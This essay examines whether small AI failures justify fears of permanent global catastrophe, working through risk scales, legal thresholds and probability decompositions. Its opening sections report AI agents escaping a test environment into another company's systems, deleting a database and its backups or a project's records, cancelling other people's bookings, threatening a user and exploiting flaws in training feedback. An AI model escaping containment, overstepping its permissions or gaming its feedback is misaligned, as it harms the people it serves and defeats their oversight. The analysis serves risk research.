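# From local failures to permanent global catastrophe: when the inference holds

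## The inference and the dispute about it

A bounded failure is an accident or malfunction that harmed only a limited area and then ended or was repaired. An existential catastrophe is human extinction, or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects or of its control over its own future. People often cite bounded failures as evidence that an existential catastrophe could happen. For example, they cite a leak from one laboratory as a reason to fear a plague that ends civilisation, or a misbehaving computer program as a reason to fear machines that displace humans.

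Artificial intelligence (AI) has made this way of arguing common. An AI agent is a program that takes a series of actions towards a goal with little human involvement. In July 2026, agents that the AI company OpenAI was testing broke out of their test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Days after OpenAI disclosed the break-in, McGee (2026) warned in *Here Comes ‘Death by AI’*, a column for The Free Press, that AI agents would soon be able to evade or eliminate people who stood in the way of their task.

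Written out, the argument runs like this:

1. Narrow AI systems have failed in limited ways.
2. More capable and more widely used systems will fail in similar ways.
3. Those failures will not stay limited.
4. Therefore a permanent catastrophe that covers the planet is a serious possibility.

Hardly anyone disputes premise 1. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue, holds more than 1,000 cases in which AI systems caused harm or nearly did, according to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025). In *AIs as Modern Genies*, Raghavan and Schneier (2026) compare three cases of very different size in which a system finished its job by means nobody had asked for. In one, an agent got somebody into a full gym class by cancelling other people's reservations. In another, an agent ran into a problem during a routine task and deleted a company's database and all its backups. The third is OpenAI's hacking test.

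A charitable reading of premise 1 replaces "narrow" with "present-day", because the agents in the news mostly run on general-purpose models. A narrow AI system does one task or a few very similar ones, such as playing chess or ranking search results, while a general-purpose system can do many kinds of task. These definitions come from the glossary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert review published in February 2026. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) treats loss of control as a risk of advanced general-purpose systems but not of narrow ones. If that is right, a chess program's mistakes are not evidence for premise 2, however many it makes.

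The failures that people worry about most are misalignment and loss of control. Misalignment is an AI system's pursuit of aims that its developers or users did not intend. Loss of control is a situation in which people cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an AI system, which is roughly how a United Nations scientific panel described it, according to the Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’*. Misalignment need not lead to loss of control, because sufficient safety measures might keep a misaligned system under control, as Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) point out in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*. Showing that stronger systems will also be misaligned therefore defends premise 2 but not premise 3.

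Premise 3 also doesn't establish that the catastrophe would be permanent, as the conclusion requires. Failures that spread without limit could cause a global catastrophe, meaning severe harm to a large part of humanity from which recovery may still be possible. The argument therefore needs another premise, that nobody will be able to undo the damage. This premise is easy to leave unstated because "it will spread everywhere" already sounds final.

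"Serious possibility" is also ambiguous. A hazard is any event or activity that could cause harm, while risk also includes how likely the harm is and how bad it would be. A bottle of bleach under the sink is a hazard in any house, but the risk is much larger in a house with a toddler. Bounded failures are good evidence of hazards, but the conclusion is about a risk. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes loss of control as a risk of uncertain likelihood and potentially extreme severity, so a person could think the probability quite low and still call the possibility serious. Two people who disagree about the conclusion may simply have different probabilities in mind, so it helps to ask them what those are.

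### Three extrapolations in one argument

Extrapolation means drawing a conclusion about cases outside the observed range. The argument contains three largely unrelated extrapolations.

The inference from small events to large ones is sometimes sound. A pan of oil that catches fire is good evidence that the house could burn down, because fire spreads to flammable things nearby and a house is full of them. People in a large city break many cups every day, but nobody concludes that a cup will eventually bring down a building, because one broken cup does not break the next. For AI systems, then, the number of incidents in a catalogue matters less than whether one incident tends to set off others.

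The inference also goes from brief harms to permanent ones. An evening's power cut gives no reason to expect a city to stay dark forever, because the fault leaves the engineers and their spare parts untouched, and people work harder to fix it the longer it lasts. By contrast, a houseplant that wilts over a dry weekend will die if it goes unwatered all summer, and watering it after that won't revive it.

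Whether a failure is permanent need not depend on its size. A failure becomes hard to undo when it destroys the means of repair, and even a small failure can do that. The Indian Express' *AI’s real danger is not the future* recounts how Claude Code, a programming agent made by the AI company Anthropic, generated a faulty command while clearing a software cache for a project that records historical inscriptions in Bengaluru. The command began deleting files. The agent took four minutes to recognise what the command was doing, and its safety system then twice blocked its attempts to stop the process. The project lost about 15 per cent of its records, including photographs of temples and coins. The loss is tiny on a global scale, but any photograph without a copy elsewhere is gone for good. The company whose agent deleted the backups along with the database had the same problem.

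Finally, the argument goes from weak systems to strong ones. This step is sounder when the weak system's failure comes from a habit rather than a lack of skill. A puppy that jumps up at visitors does no damage, but if it keeps the habit, it will predictably knock them over when it weighs forty kilos. A learner driver stalls at every junction for lack of skill, which grows with practice, so nobody expects the same driver to stall more dangerously ten years later in a faster car.

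Today's AI failures include both sorts. A chatbot's wrong answer in arithmetic looks like the learner's stall, while finding a loophole in a test looks more like the puppy's habit. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites early evidence that more capable systems are more likely to exploit flaws in the feedback that developers use to train them. The report also describes an early version of a leading chatbot that told a user it could blackmail, hack and expose them, but states that it is unclear whether such episodes foreshadow anything worse. The philosopher Leonard Dung and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy have both defended the inference from present failures to future ones.

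One of these extrapolations can be correct even if another is wrong. For example, a much stronger AI system might fail in the same ways as today's systems, yet do damage that is local and lasts only a few hours.

### Why support for one step is not support for the whole

In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, a preprint from October, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) write, "Evidence supporting one step does not automatically support the entire pathway." An initial failure, its spread, the collapse of a protective barrier and the loss of any realistic chance of recovery each need their own explanation. The paper is a conceptual framework without data, and it gives no probability of extinction. But its point about evidence does not depend on data, because it follows from how probabilities combine.

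A conditional probability is the probability of one event given that another has happened. Suppose that one kitchen in a hundred has a pan fire in a given year, and that one pan fire in fifty spreads to the rest of the house. The one in fifty is a conditional probability because it applies only to kitchens where a pan is already burning. Before any pan catches fire, the chance that a given kitchen starts a house fire this way in a year is one in a hundred times one in fifty, or one in 5,000. Once a pan is burning, the chance rises to one in fifty, which is still far from certain. Seeing the pan burn gives its owner no new information about how often pan fires spread.

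A bounded AI failure works in much the same way. It removes doubt about whether such a failure can happen, but it has much less effect on the probability that such a failure spreads if it happens, or that the damage is permanent if it spreads. If anything, an incident that people contained is one piece of evidence that such failures can be contained. The word "automatically" in the Sienickis' sentence matters here, because one event can bear on several steps. If agents hide what they did, that is evidence about misbehaviour and also about whether people will notice the next case in time, but someone still has to show explicitly how it bears on each step.

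Sienicki and Sienicki suggest studying narrower quantities that researchers can observe, such as the probability of timely detection given a specified dangerous behaviour, or of successful intervention given timely detection. They warn that recovery rates from local incidents do not directly estimate the chance of recovery from a civilisation-scale disaster.

The case for existential risk from AI also does not depend on the incidents. Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, sets out the standard case without citing any. It holds that if people build superhuman AI systems, those systems are likely to pursue goals, the goals will probably be about as bad for humans as an empty universe, and the systems would be able to take control of the future. Grace then lists gaps in this argument. For instance, training might give a system goals that differ only slightly from human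 ones, and a slight difference may not be catastrophic. Showing that the incidents prove little therefore leaves this older argument and its gaps unchanged.

### Who disputes which premise

Some people accept the whole argument or something close to it. Nate Soares, co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, believes that the race towards superintelligence (AI that outthinks humans in every domain) threatens humanity's survival. A DT Next columnist had once thought it premature to write about that claim, but returned to it in an August 2026 piece because of the summer's incidents. The New York Times' *When AI goes rogue* (2026) reported on an open letter in which more than 1,300 people, many from the leading AI companies, urged the US government to back an international effort to "deliberately pace" the most advanced AI.

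Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, defends premise 3. According to the Hindustan Times, he said in November 2026 that significant loss-of-control events were already happening in cyberspace and could easily occur in financial markets. Financial contagion would be a large step up in scale, though well short of a permanent catastrophe.

Yoshua Bengio, co-chair of the United Nations panel, makes the weaker claim that science cannot currently guarantee that increasingly capable AI will not cause catastrophic harm (quoted in Business Standard, 2026). In the summary that the United Nations (2026) issued on 1 July, the panel warned that current safeguards cannot keep pace with AI's capabilities. Science could lack that guarantee even if the probability of catastrophic harm were very small, so Bengio's statement supports caution more than it supports the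 conclusion.

Some people dispute Premise 2 because they think the incidents reveal more about companies than about AI. *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2026) says that cybersecurity practitioners largely blame a failure to take basic precautions. A Bloomberg editorial, reprinted in The Korea Times as *AI's risks are no reason for panic*, agrees and adds that newer models often do better than their predecessors on safety benchmarks. If better-built test environments would have prevented the incidents, stronger systems won't necessarily repeat them. Eryk Salvaggio, a Cambridge researcher whose argument The Indian Express summarised in September 2026, objects to calling a system "scheming" or "rogue" because these words imply an intention that its behaviour may not establish.

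Kapoor and Narayanan mainly dispute premise 3. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argued that people can and should stay in control of AI, and that this requires neither drastic policy nor technical breakthroughs. By September 2026 they had conceded that they were too confident that companies would take basic precautions. They remain cautiously optimistic that methods of controlling agents can keep pace with capabilities, but only if companies invest enough in those methods. This condition narrows their disagreement with the more worried camp, much of which now comes from their forecast of how companies will behave and their view that money spent on control does more good than money spent on alignment.

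Other observers treat the incidents as expected. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026) places three of them at Level 2 of its risk scale for loss of control. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, would even welcome such incidents, because a limited shock lets institutions prepare. It cites as a precedent the Morris worm of 1988, a student's experiment that infected about 10 per cent of the machines on the internet.

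The *International AI Safety Report 2026* takes a middle position. It reports that experts disagree sharply, and it finds early signs of the relevant capabilities in current systems, but not at levels that would enable loss of control. That judgement predates the July incident.

### Two opposite errors

One error is to treat every small failure as a sample of existential catastrophe. A sample is informative when it resembles the rest of what it was drawn from, and nobody has shown that bounded failures resemble existential catastrophes in this way. The term "loss of control" makes the error easy because it is used for both. *Signals in the Noise* (2026) notes that a chatbot which gets round one of its restrictions is technically a loss-of-control event, while the older literature used the same idea for a single threshold beyond which humanity's survival is at stake. Someone can establish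 that loss of control happened in the weak sense and then discuss extinction under the same name. The remedy is to ask each time which event the speaker means and what people could still do about it.

The opposite error is to treat every contained failure as proof that future failures will be contained too. Before a first existential catastrophe, the record would contain none, whether one was imminent or would never happen. A clean record therefore cannot settle the matter. A long one may still be some evidence of safety if the systems and safeguards stay much the same, but with AI they do not. A commentary in Fortune (2026) similarly criticizes safety tests because they can show that a system is dangerous but not that it is safe.

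A better version of the optimistic argument is that AI will fail in small ways first and people will learn from those failures. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy (2023), in *AI Risk Skepticism*, quote this argument from a 2019 interview with the researcher Rohin Shah, and reply that no one knows how quickly AI will advance or how a future system might fail. Their reply shows only that people might learn too late.

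Kapoor and Narayanan now have evidence on Shah's side. The misbehaviour of the 2026 agents became public while the agents were still far from causing serious harm and bad at hiding their traces. This supports the case for early warning, although agents that hid their traces well would be missing from the sample.

A variant of the same error is to mistake weak evidence for a low probability. Uuk and colleagues reviewed 19 studies of eight properties that could contribute to loss of control, such as strategic deception and the ability to copy oneself to new machines, and judged loss of control "weakly plausible". They use the phrase to describe the strength and direction of the evidence and state explicitly that it is not an estimate of probability, so it does not mean "unlikely". The studies covered systems available up to mid-2025, and none scored high on whether its results would carry over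 to real use.

Anyone judging an argument of this kind can start by measuring how far the harm reached and how long it lasted, then split the claim into links and give each a probability. They can then check what past events and near misses suggest about larger events. Next, they can test whether the failure can spread and, separately, whether the damage would be permanent. Finally, they can ask whether evidence from weaker systems applies to stronger ones.

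## How to describe how far a harm reaches and how long it lasts

Anyone who argues from a small harm to a planetary one should first state the size of the small harm. Three quantities cover most of what the argument needs. Scope is how many people and how much of the world the harm reaches. Severity is how badly it harms each person. Persistence is how long it lasts and how hard it is to stop.

People tend to fold scope, severity and duration into a single word like "massive" or "minor". The deletion of the temple photographs in Bengaluru shows why each needs a separate entry. Its scope was one project and the people who use its records. Its severity was moderate, since the project kept most of the photographs. The deleting has stopped, but part of the loss is permanent. Recording only "minor incident" would leave out that permanence, which is the one feature this case shares with much worse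 ones.

The record should separate the harm that occurred from the harm that someone thinks could have occurred, because the argument is about the latter. It should also include a date, since some harms take years to appear.

### Bostrom's grid

*Existential Risks*, by the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2002), contains the best-known chart for describing how far a harm reaches and how long it lasts. It sorts risks by the size of the group in danger (personal, local or global) and by whether the group could recover. An "endurable" risk causes damage that people can recover from or find ways to cope with, while a "terminal" risk would kill them or cripple them irreversibly. A stolen car is personal and endurable, while a genocide is local and terminal. Existential risks are those that are both global and terminal.

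The later version, in Bostrom's *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), has fifteen boxes instead of six. The examples are Bostrom's own:

| Scope | Imperceptible | Endurable | Crushing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pan-generational | One original Picasso painting destroyed | Destruction of cultural heritage | Existential risk |
| Trans-generational | One species of beetle lost | Dark age | Ageing |
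| Global | Warming by 0.01 °C | Thinning of the ozone layer | Short-lived global tyranny |
| Local | Congestion from one extra vehicle | Recession in one country | Genocide |
| Personal | Loss of one hair | Stolen car | Fatal car crash |

Bostrom classifies harms by scope and severity. A personal harm affects one person, a local harm affects a region or a distinct group, and a global harm affects all or most of the human population. A trans-generational harm affects humanity for many generations, and a pan-generational harm affects all or almost all future generations. In terms of severity, people barely notice an imperceptible harm. An endurable harm is significant but does not completely ruin anyone's quality of life, and a crushing harm causes death or a permanent and drastic fall in quality of life. An existential risk is at least pan-generational in scope and at least crushing in severity.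 Bostrom also left room for harms that are "cosmic" in scope or "hellish" in severity.

Bostrom's scope axis combines reach with time, since the top two rows of the grid differ from the global row in duration. In the 2002 version, time was part of the other axis, in the difference between endurable and terminal. Neither version has a separate axis for how long a harm lasts. A permanent loss to one small community belongs in the local row, where nothing marks it as permanent.

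*Endgame Philosophy*, the opening chapter of *Calamity Theory*, a book critical of this field, objects that Bostrom's grid sets the bar for "existential" unnecessarily high and so leaves out mass suffering that humanity would survive. Bostrom wrote in 2002 that the worst wars and plagues were "mere ripples" from the perspective of humankind as a whole, although he warned in the same essay that a risk isn't acceptable just because it is endurable. The objection is strong against anyone who uses the grid to decide whose suffering deserves attention. It matters less for judging an inference, because there the "existential" box only defines what the conclusion claims.

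### Duration and repair are different things

Andreas Klinke and Ortwin Renn, who study how governments manage risk, use a longer list. The German Advisory Council on Global Change developed most of it in the 1990s from expert surveys, and Klinke and Renn refined it in 2002. Klinke and Renn (2006), in *Systemic Risks as Challenge for Policy Making in Risk Governance*, define four criteria that describe an event's extent:

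- Extent of damage is the amount of harm in natural units, such as deaths, injuries or lost production.
- Ubiquity is how widely the damage spreads geographically.
- Persistency is how long the damage lasts.
- Reversibility is whether people can restore the situation that existed before, for example by replanting a forest or cleaning a river.

Persistence, or how long damage lasts if left alone, is easy to confuse with reversibility, or whether people can repair it. A polluted lake might stay dirty for fifty years if nobody does anything but only five if somebody pays to clean it. That damage is persistent and reversible. A lake's only population of a fish species may die in a single afternoon, and no amount of money will bring that population back. An argument that a catastrophe would be permanent therefore has to show that the damage would last a long time if left alone and that people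 could not repair it.

The remaining criteria are probability, other kinds of uncertainty, delay between cause and damage, unfair distribution of risks and benefits, and the potential for social conflict. Klinke and Renn describe a class of risks, named after Pandora's box, whose damage is wide, persistent and irreversible, and which people often discover only after the cause has spread everywhere. Because of this delay, a low damage figure recorded for a recent event in this class may only mean that people have not yet discovered much of the damage.

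Klinke and Renn saw that officials might not have time for so many criteria, so they proposed sorting risks into a normal, an intermediate and an intolerable area. For a normal risk, where the damage is limited, brief and reversible, multiplying probability by damage gives a fair measure of the threat. The calculation is less reliable for risks outside that area, of which existential catastrophe is about the most extreme, because the damage may be global or irreversible and nobody knows its size well.

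### Apollo Research's three degrees of loss of control

In November 2025 the AI safety organisation Apollo Research published a classification specific to loss of control. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) reviewed 130 works from universities, think tanks and governments and looked for scenarios, meaning passages that explain in detail how an AI system could cause a given outcome. Forty scenarios met at least one of four published definitions of loss of control. The researchers then kept only the 12 whose economic damage they could estimate. Four of these end in human extinction. The others involve engineered pandemics, damage to critical infrastructure, war, a cyber incident, economic disruption and the manipulation of people.

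Stix and colleagues placed the 12 scenarios on two axes, severity and persistence. Severity is how many people an event affects and how badly, so it combines what Bostrom separated into scope and severity. A middling severity score could describe a slight harm to a whole continent or the destruction of one town. Persistence is how hard it is to interrupt the harm, which includes stopping both the AI system and any process it has set off. They compare this to halting a row of dominoes partway through without standing the fallen ones back up. Persistence doesn't cover whether the damage can be repaired, so the Bengaluru deletion would score low on it even though some of the photographs are gone for good.

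The classification has three degrees:

- A deviation causes some harm or inconvenience and is relatively easy to contain.
- Bounded loss of control causes great damage and is difficult to contain, but people can contain it, possibly at great cost.
- Strict loss of control is maximally severe and permanent, as human extinction would be.

The word "bounded" can mislead, because Apollo's bounded category runs up to global catastrophes. Most small failures in the news fall far below it and count as deviations on this scale. The researchers' examples of deviations are an agent that wiped a database despite an instruction to change nothing, and a shopping agent that bought something when its user had asked only for the cheapest option.

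Stix and colleagues set the boundary between deviation and bounded loss of control at about $1.4 billion of damage. They based it on a 2011 risk assessment by the US Department of Homeland Security and other agencies, which counted a cyberattack on data as a national-level event if it cost at least $1 billion. They then adjusted that figure for inflation. The same assessment used $100 million for earthquakes, floods and several other hazards, and choosing that threshold would have made the boundary ten times lower. Stix and colleagues found no figure in the literature for the upper boundary, existential catastrophe, so they set it at about $550 trillion for illustration.

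Both axes are logarithmic, so equal distances represent equal multiples. Damage of $1 scores 0 and damage of $550 trillion scores 100. Damage of $1.4 billion scores 62, so a reader glancing at the graph could easily conclude that such an event is well over halfway to extinction, though $1.4 billion is only about 1/390,000 of $550 trillion.

A more serious limit, which the researchers admit, is that they used the same dollar estimate for severity and persistence because few of the scenarios described persistence in any detail. Every point therefore has the same score on both axes, and the graph cannot show whether severe events tend to be persistent. They defend the shortcut by pointing out that longer blackouts, heatwaves and recessions cost more. This is reasonable for comparing two blackouts, but not for comparing different kinds of event. The official investigation of the 2003 blackout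 in the northeastern United States and Canada put the US cost at $4 billion to $10 billion. Apollo's formula converts that cost to a persistence score of 65 to 68 out of 100, although the power cut lasted four days at most in the worst-hit parts of the US.

Apollo Research's *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) concedes that extinction may be overrepresented among the 12 scenarios because its cost is unusually easy to calculate, and suggests that later work could measure health or wellbeing instead of money. The summary on the paper's web page calls the taxonomy "approximate rather than numerically sharp".

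Because none of the 12 scenarios falls below the $1.4 billion line, Stix and colleagues infer that "loss of control" does not cover today's AI failures. But they mostly selected works about the implications of future AI progress, which are unlikely to discuss small failures such as a mistaken purchase. They also left human disempowerment out of their study because it is so uncertain. The graph therefore has no point for a future in which people survive but permanently lose control of their affairs, which would be an existential catastrophe by the usual definition.

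Still, the vocabulary is useful, because it gives separate names to the very different events that people call "loss of control".

### Warning levels that track behaviour

The Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, has a scale with a different purpose. Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Risk*, borrowed a method that intelligence agencies use to warn of coming threats. They list seven indicators, including deception, scheming and the unauthorised acquisition of resources, and rate how often and where these appear. Level 0 is normal operation with no indicators anywhere. Above it are five warning levels:

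- Level 1: indicators appear only in research or controlled tests.
- Level 2: isolated incidents occur in real use, or several research findings point to the same indicator.
- Level 3: several incidents in real use follow a consistent pattern, or two or more indicators appear together.
- Level 4: incidents are widespread, three or more indicators appear in one case, systems conceal what they do, or measurable harm has occurred.
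- Level 5: the means of control have broken down, corrections do not work, and harm occurs at scale.

A level on this scale mostly describes behaviour. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues first mention measurable harm at Level 4, so an agent that deletes a company's database in a single freak incident could count as Level 2 by one criterion and Level 4 by another. The institute later placed three of the 2026 incidents at Level 2. That rating indicates that the behaviour was still sporadic, but not how many people each incident harmed.

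The scale does account for permanence. In the Institute for Security and Technology's *Q&A* (2026), Verma explains that the move from Level 3 to Level 4 depends on whether people can still reverse the situation. Reversing it means returning the AI system to a safe state without destructive measures. People can regain control of a system and still be unable to undo what it did.

Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, first distinguishes cases where regaining control is "extremely costly" from those where it is "impossible". This distinction is the right one for an argument about existential catastrophe because recovery is still possible in the first group.

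### How far legal thresholds lie below a planetary catastrophe

Laws and company policies also use words like "catastrophic" and "severe", often with numerical thresholds. Under California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), in force since January 2026, a catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that an advanced AI model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion of property damage. The harm must come from a single incident, so a thousand separate accidents with one death each would not count. The routes to harm that the law covers include a model evading its developer's control.

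New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025 with a threshold of 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. Amendments have since brought the act into line with California's law, and it takes effect in January 2027. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework addresses "severe harm", which the company defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage.

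As Stix and colleagues note, the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats loss of control as a systemic risk, which must have a significant impact on the EU market and be able to spread at scale. The code sets no threshold in deaths or dollars for loss of control. The EU's AI Act separately defines a "serious incident", for which one death is enough.

Powers of ten make it easier to compare these figures with the world's population of about eight billion. Multiplying 100 deaths by ten eight times gives ten billion, so an event that kills 100 people is a little under eight powers of ten smaller than one that kills everyone on Earth.

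| Threshold | People harmed | Powers of ten below eight billion |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, serious incident | 1 | 9.9 |
| California's SB 53 | More than 50 | 8.2 |
| RAISE Act as first passed | 100 or more | 7.9 |
| OpenAI's "severe harm" | Thousands | 6 to 7 |
| "Catastrophic" in *The AI Risk Spectrum* | About 800 million | 1 |

The academic definition in the last row sets the threshold at about 10 per cent of the global population. Whether an event meets it can depend on whether one counts only deaths. *The AI Risk Spectrum* gives the 1918 influenza as an example of a catastrophe and puts its toll at 50 to 100 million deaths. That was roughly 3 to 6 per cent of the people then alive, so the pandemic meets the threshold only if one also counts people who fell ill and recovered. The legal thresholds also combine deaths with serious injuries, so the table, if anything, understates the gaps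 between the thresholds.

Thresholds set in money are closer to extinction than thresholds set in numbers of people. A loss of $1 billion is 5.7 powers of ten below the $550 trillion that Stix and colleagues use for extinction, while California's figure of 50 people is 8.2 powers of ten below the whole population. OpenAI's threshold of hundreds of billions of dollars is only about three or four below. The same incident can therefore look closer to extinction when described by its cost than by its death toll, so it is better to give both.

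This doesn't make the thresholds too low, since 50 deaths is a terrible event and legislators want companies to plan for disasters far smaller than global ones. But an incident can be "catastrophic" under California's definition and still be a hundred-millionth of the size required for an existential argument. The thresholds also don't address how long the harm lasts, except for one clause in the EU's definition of a serious incident about "irreversible" disruption of critical infrastructure.

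A gap in powers of ten is also not a probability, because how hard it is to cross depends on whether the harm spreads.

Death tolls stop being informative for the largest harms. Bostrom quotes the philosopher Derek Parfit, who compared peace with a nuclear war that kills 99 per cent of people and another that kills everyone. The death tolls of the two wars differ by less than a hundredth of a power of ten. Parfit nevertheless thought the difference between the wars much greater than the difference between peace and the smaller war, because only the larger one ends human history. Nearly all of the difference between the wars is in how long the harm lasts.

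### Five events side by side

The table below has separate columns for reach, severity, the end of the event and the lasting damage. The blackout happened in 2003, a faulty CrowdStrike security update caused the computer outage in July 2024, and the extinct species is the dodo, a bird that lived only on Mauritius.

| Event | Reach | Harm to those reached | When the event ended | What stayed damaged |
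|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regional blackout | About 50 million people in two countries | Mostly inconvenience and lost income, with some deaths | Within days | Very little |
| Worldwide computer outage | Airlines, hospitals, banks and other organisations in many countries | Cancelled flights, delayed treatment, lost work | Within days for most | Very little |
| Chernobyl nuclear accident, 1986 | Nearby towns worst, with fallout over much of Europe | About 30 early deaths, and later cancer deaths whose number is in dispute | The fire burned for about ten days | People still cannot freely resettle the exclusion zone after 40 years |
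| Black Death | Europe, western Asia and North Africa | Death for about a third of Europe's people | The first wave took several years | Europe's population needed well over a century to recover |
| Extinction of the dodo | One island | Death for every dodo, and little harm to people | Late seventeenth century | The species, permanently so far |

How far a harm reaches doesn't reliably indicate how long it lasts. Of the five cases, the computer outage had the widest geographical reach but almost no lasting effects. The dodo's extinction affected one island, and nobody has reversed it in more than three centuries.

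Chernobyl clearly shows that an event can end long before its consequences do. Firefighters put out the reactor fire in days, but the ground around it will stay contaminated for generations. By Apollo's definition of persistence, the accident was fairly easy to interrupt, though the people who did it suffered terribly. By Klinke and Renn's criteria, it scores high on persistency and low on reversibility, though the damage is limited to a small part of the world.

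The Black Death is the closest of the five to a global catastrophe. It affected a wide area, its severity was crushing, and its effects lasted for generations. But Europe's population eventually grew past its old level, so the plague does not count as existential on Bostrom's grid.

In the dodo's row, unlike the others, the entry depends on whose harm is being recorded. The event was as severe and permanent as possible for dodos, but barely noticeable to humanity at the time. People arguing about existential catastrophe sometimes cite the extinction of other species as a precedent. The comparison may be fair, but its scope is then "all dodos", and anyone making it has to explain why humans, who live on every continent, are in a similar position.

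Five hand-picked events cannot show how often widespread harms last. Wide reach and long duration may well go together more often than the table suggests, since a wider disaster leaves fewer unaffected people to help with repairs. But that is a claim about how recovery works, and it needs evidence beyond the size of the event.

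## How to split the claim into links and give each a probability

Most harmful events pose essentially no risk of human extinction, however many people they hurt. *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction* (Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg, 2020) explains this with three defences that an event would have to get past to kill everyone. This model is a good starting point for splitting an argument into links, because each defence's failure is one link and can have its own probability.

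### Three stages and three defences

A catastrophe starts when prevention fails. People usually give up activities that hurt them, so a catastrophe must either happen with little human involvement, as an asteroid strike does, or come from something people do despite that tendency. People can cause harm because nobody foresees it, because they foresee it but have an accident anyway, or because they want to cause it. Millions of people can also carry on with a harmful activity because nobody gains by stopping alone.

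The damage reaches global scale when the response fails, meaning that people cannot limit the harm once it has begun. An asteroid impact gives them no time to respond because the damage is enormous from the start. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues use "leverage" for damage that grows in a few huge jumps, as when a false alarm leads a handful of officials to start a nuclear war, and "cascading" for damage that grows in many moderate steps, as in an epidemic. A cascade usually gives people the most chances to respond, unless it is very fast, is hard to recognise or destroys cooperation.

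The catastrophe reaches everyone when resilience fails. People live all over the planet, and some go months without outside contact or have several years of stored food. A catastrophe can reach even these people if it is everywhere, like a toxin spread throughout the atmosphere, if it travels with people, or if someone or something hunts down survivors. It can also wipe out humanity slowly, by ruining the environment or destroying an ability that society never regains.

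One of their examples is an AI system that improves itself unexpectedly fast and then kills people to stop them interfering with its aims. Prevention fails because nobody foresaw the danger, response fails because the system gains its power in one jump, and resilience fails because the system seeks out any survivors. An agent that deletes a company's database has got past prevention, but not response or resilience.

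### The product and a worked example

Cotton-Barratt and colleagues write the probability of extinction from a given risk, over a stated period, as a product:

*p* = *c* × *g* × *e*

- *c* is the probability that the risk gets past prevention and causes a catastrophe.
- *g* is the probability that the catastrophe becomes global, given that it has happened.
- *e* is the probability that it ends in extinction, given that it has become global.

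The formula covers only extinction. For an argument about existential catastrophe, *e* also has to include outcomes that leave survivors but from which humanity never recovers. Since the argument starts from bounded failures, it is convenient to replace *c* with the number of such failures in a year.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that there are ten bounded failures a year, that one in 1,000 of them becomes a global catastrophe, and that humanity never recovers from one global catastrophe in 100. The chance of an existential catastrophe is then about 10 × 1/1,000 × 1/100, or 1 in 10,000 a year, which is about 1 per cent over a century.

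The number in the middle is the hardest to know, and the answer moves in step with it:

| Chance that a bounded failure becomes global | Chance of existential catastrophe per year |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 1 in 10 | 1 in 100 |

A better count of incidents does little to reduce this uncertainty, because it narrows only the first factor. If researchers find that there were twenty failures a year instead of ten, the estimate doubles, but the uncertainty in the middle link still spans a factor of 10,000.

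The outcomes of past failures are evidence about the middle link, but they narrow the range slowly. If one failure in ten went global, three years without a global catastrophe would have a probability of about 4 per cent, so three such years are decent evidence against the bottom row of the table. Equally good evidence against 1 in 1,000 would take three centuries at the same rate of failures, and the AI systems would have to stay the same throughout.

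The count and the middle link must also refer to the same kind of failure. Adding 990 trivial cases, such as cancelled gym bookings, to the ten serious ones raises the count to 1,000 failures a year but makes the average failure much less likely to spread. Keeping the old probability of 1 in 1,000 would make the answer a hundred times larger even though the danger hasn't changed.

### Carlsmith's six premises

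The best-known estimate of this kind for AI is now mainly of historical interest. In 2021 the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, wrote *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, which asks whether AI systems will take power from humanity by 2070. He gave each of six premises a probability on the assumption that the earlier ones were true. In paraphrase, they are:

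| Premise | Probability |
|---|---|
| People can affordably build AI systems that are highly capable, make plans and understand what power would let them do | 65% |
| Developers have strong reasons to build and use them | 80% |
| It is much harder to build systems that never seek unintended power than to build ones that do but still look worth using | 40% |
| Some systems in use do seek such power, and together cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% |
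| The problem grows until almost everyone has lost power for good | 40% |
| This loss amounts to an existential catastrophe | 95% |

The product of Carlsmith's probabilities is about 5 per cent. In 2022 he raised his overall estimate to more than 10 per cent. There is no standard method for such estimates, as *The AI Risk Spectrum* points out, so both figures are one person's judgement about events that have never happened.

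Only the last two premises take the argument from a limited disaster to an existential one, and their probabilities multiply to 38 per cent. Progress in AI since 2021 mostly affects the earlier premises. For someone who is now certain of the first premise, raising its probability from 65 to 100 per cent increases the product of all the premises only to about 8 per cent.

The 40 per cent for growth does not apply to a present-day incident, because Carlsmith's figure assumes that highly capable systems have already sought power and done over $1 trillion of damage. That is about 700 times the $1.4 billion threshold that Stix and colleagues set between a deviation and bounded loss of control. The chance that a deleted database leads to the same outcome must be far smaller, because several of the conditions Carlsmith assumed have not been met.

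The same 40 per cent also covers two questions that should be separate: whether the loss of power would reach nearly everyone, and whether it would be permanent. It could combine a 50 per cent chance of reaching nearly everyone with an 80 per cent chance of permanence, or the other way round, and the two versions call for different evidence and different precautions. The final 95 per cent doesn't separate them, because it concerns whether a permanent loss of power counts as an "existential catastrophe", which is mostly a question of values.

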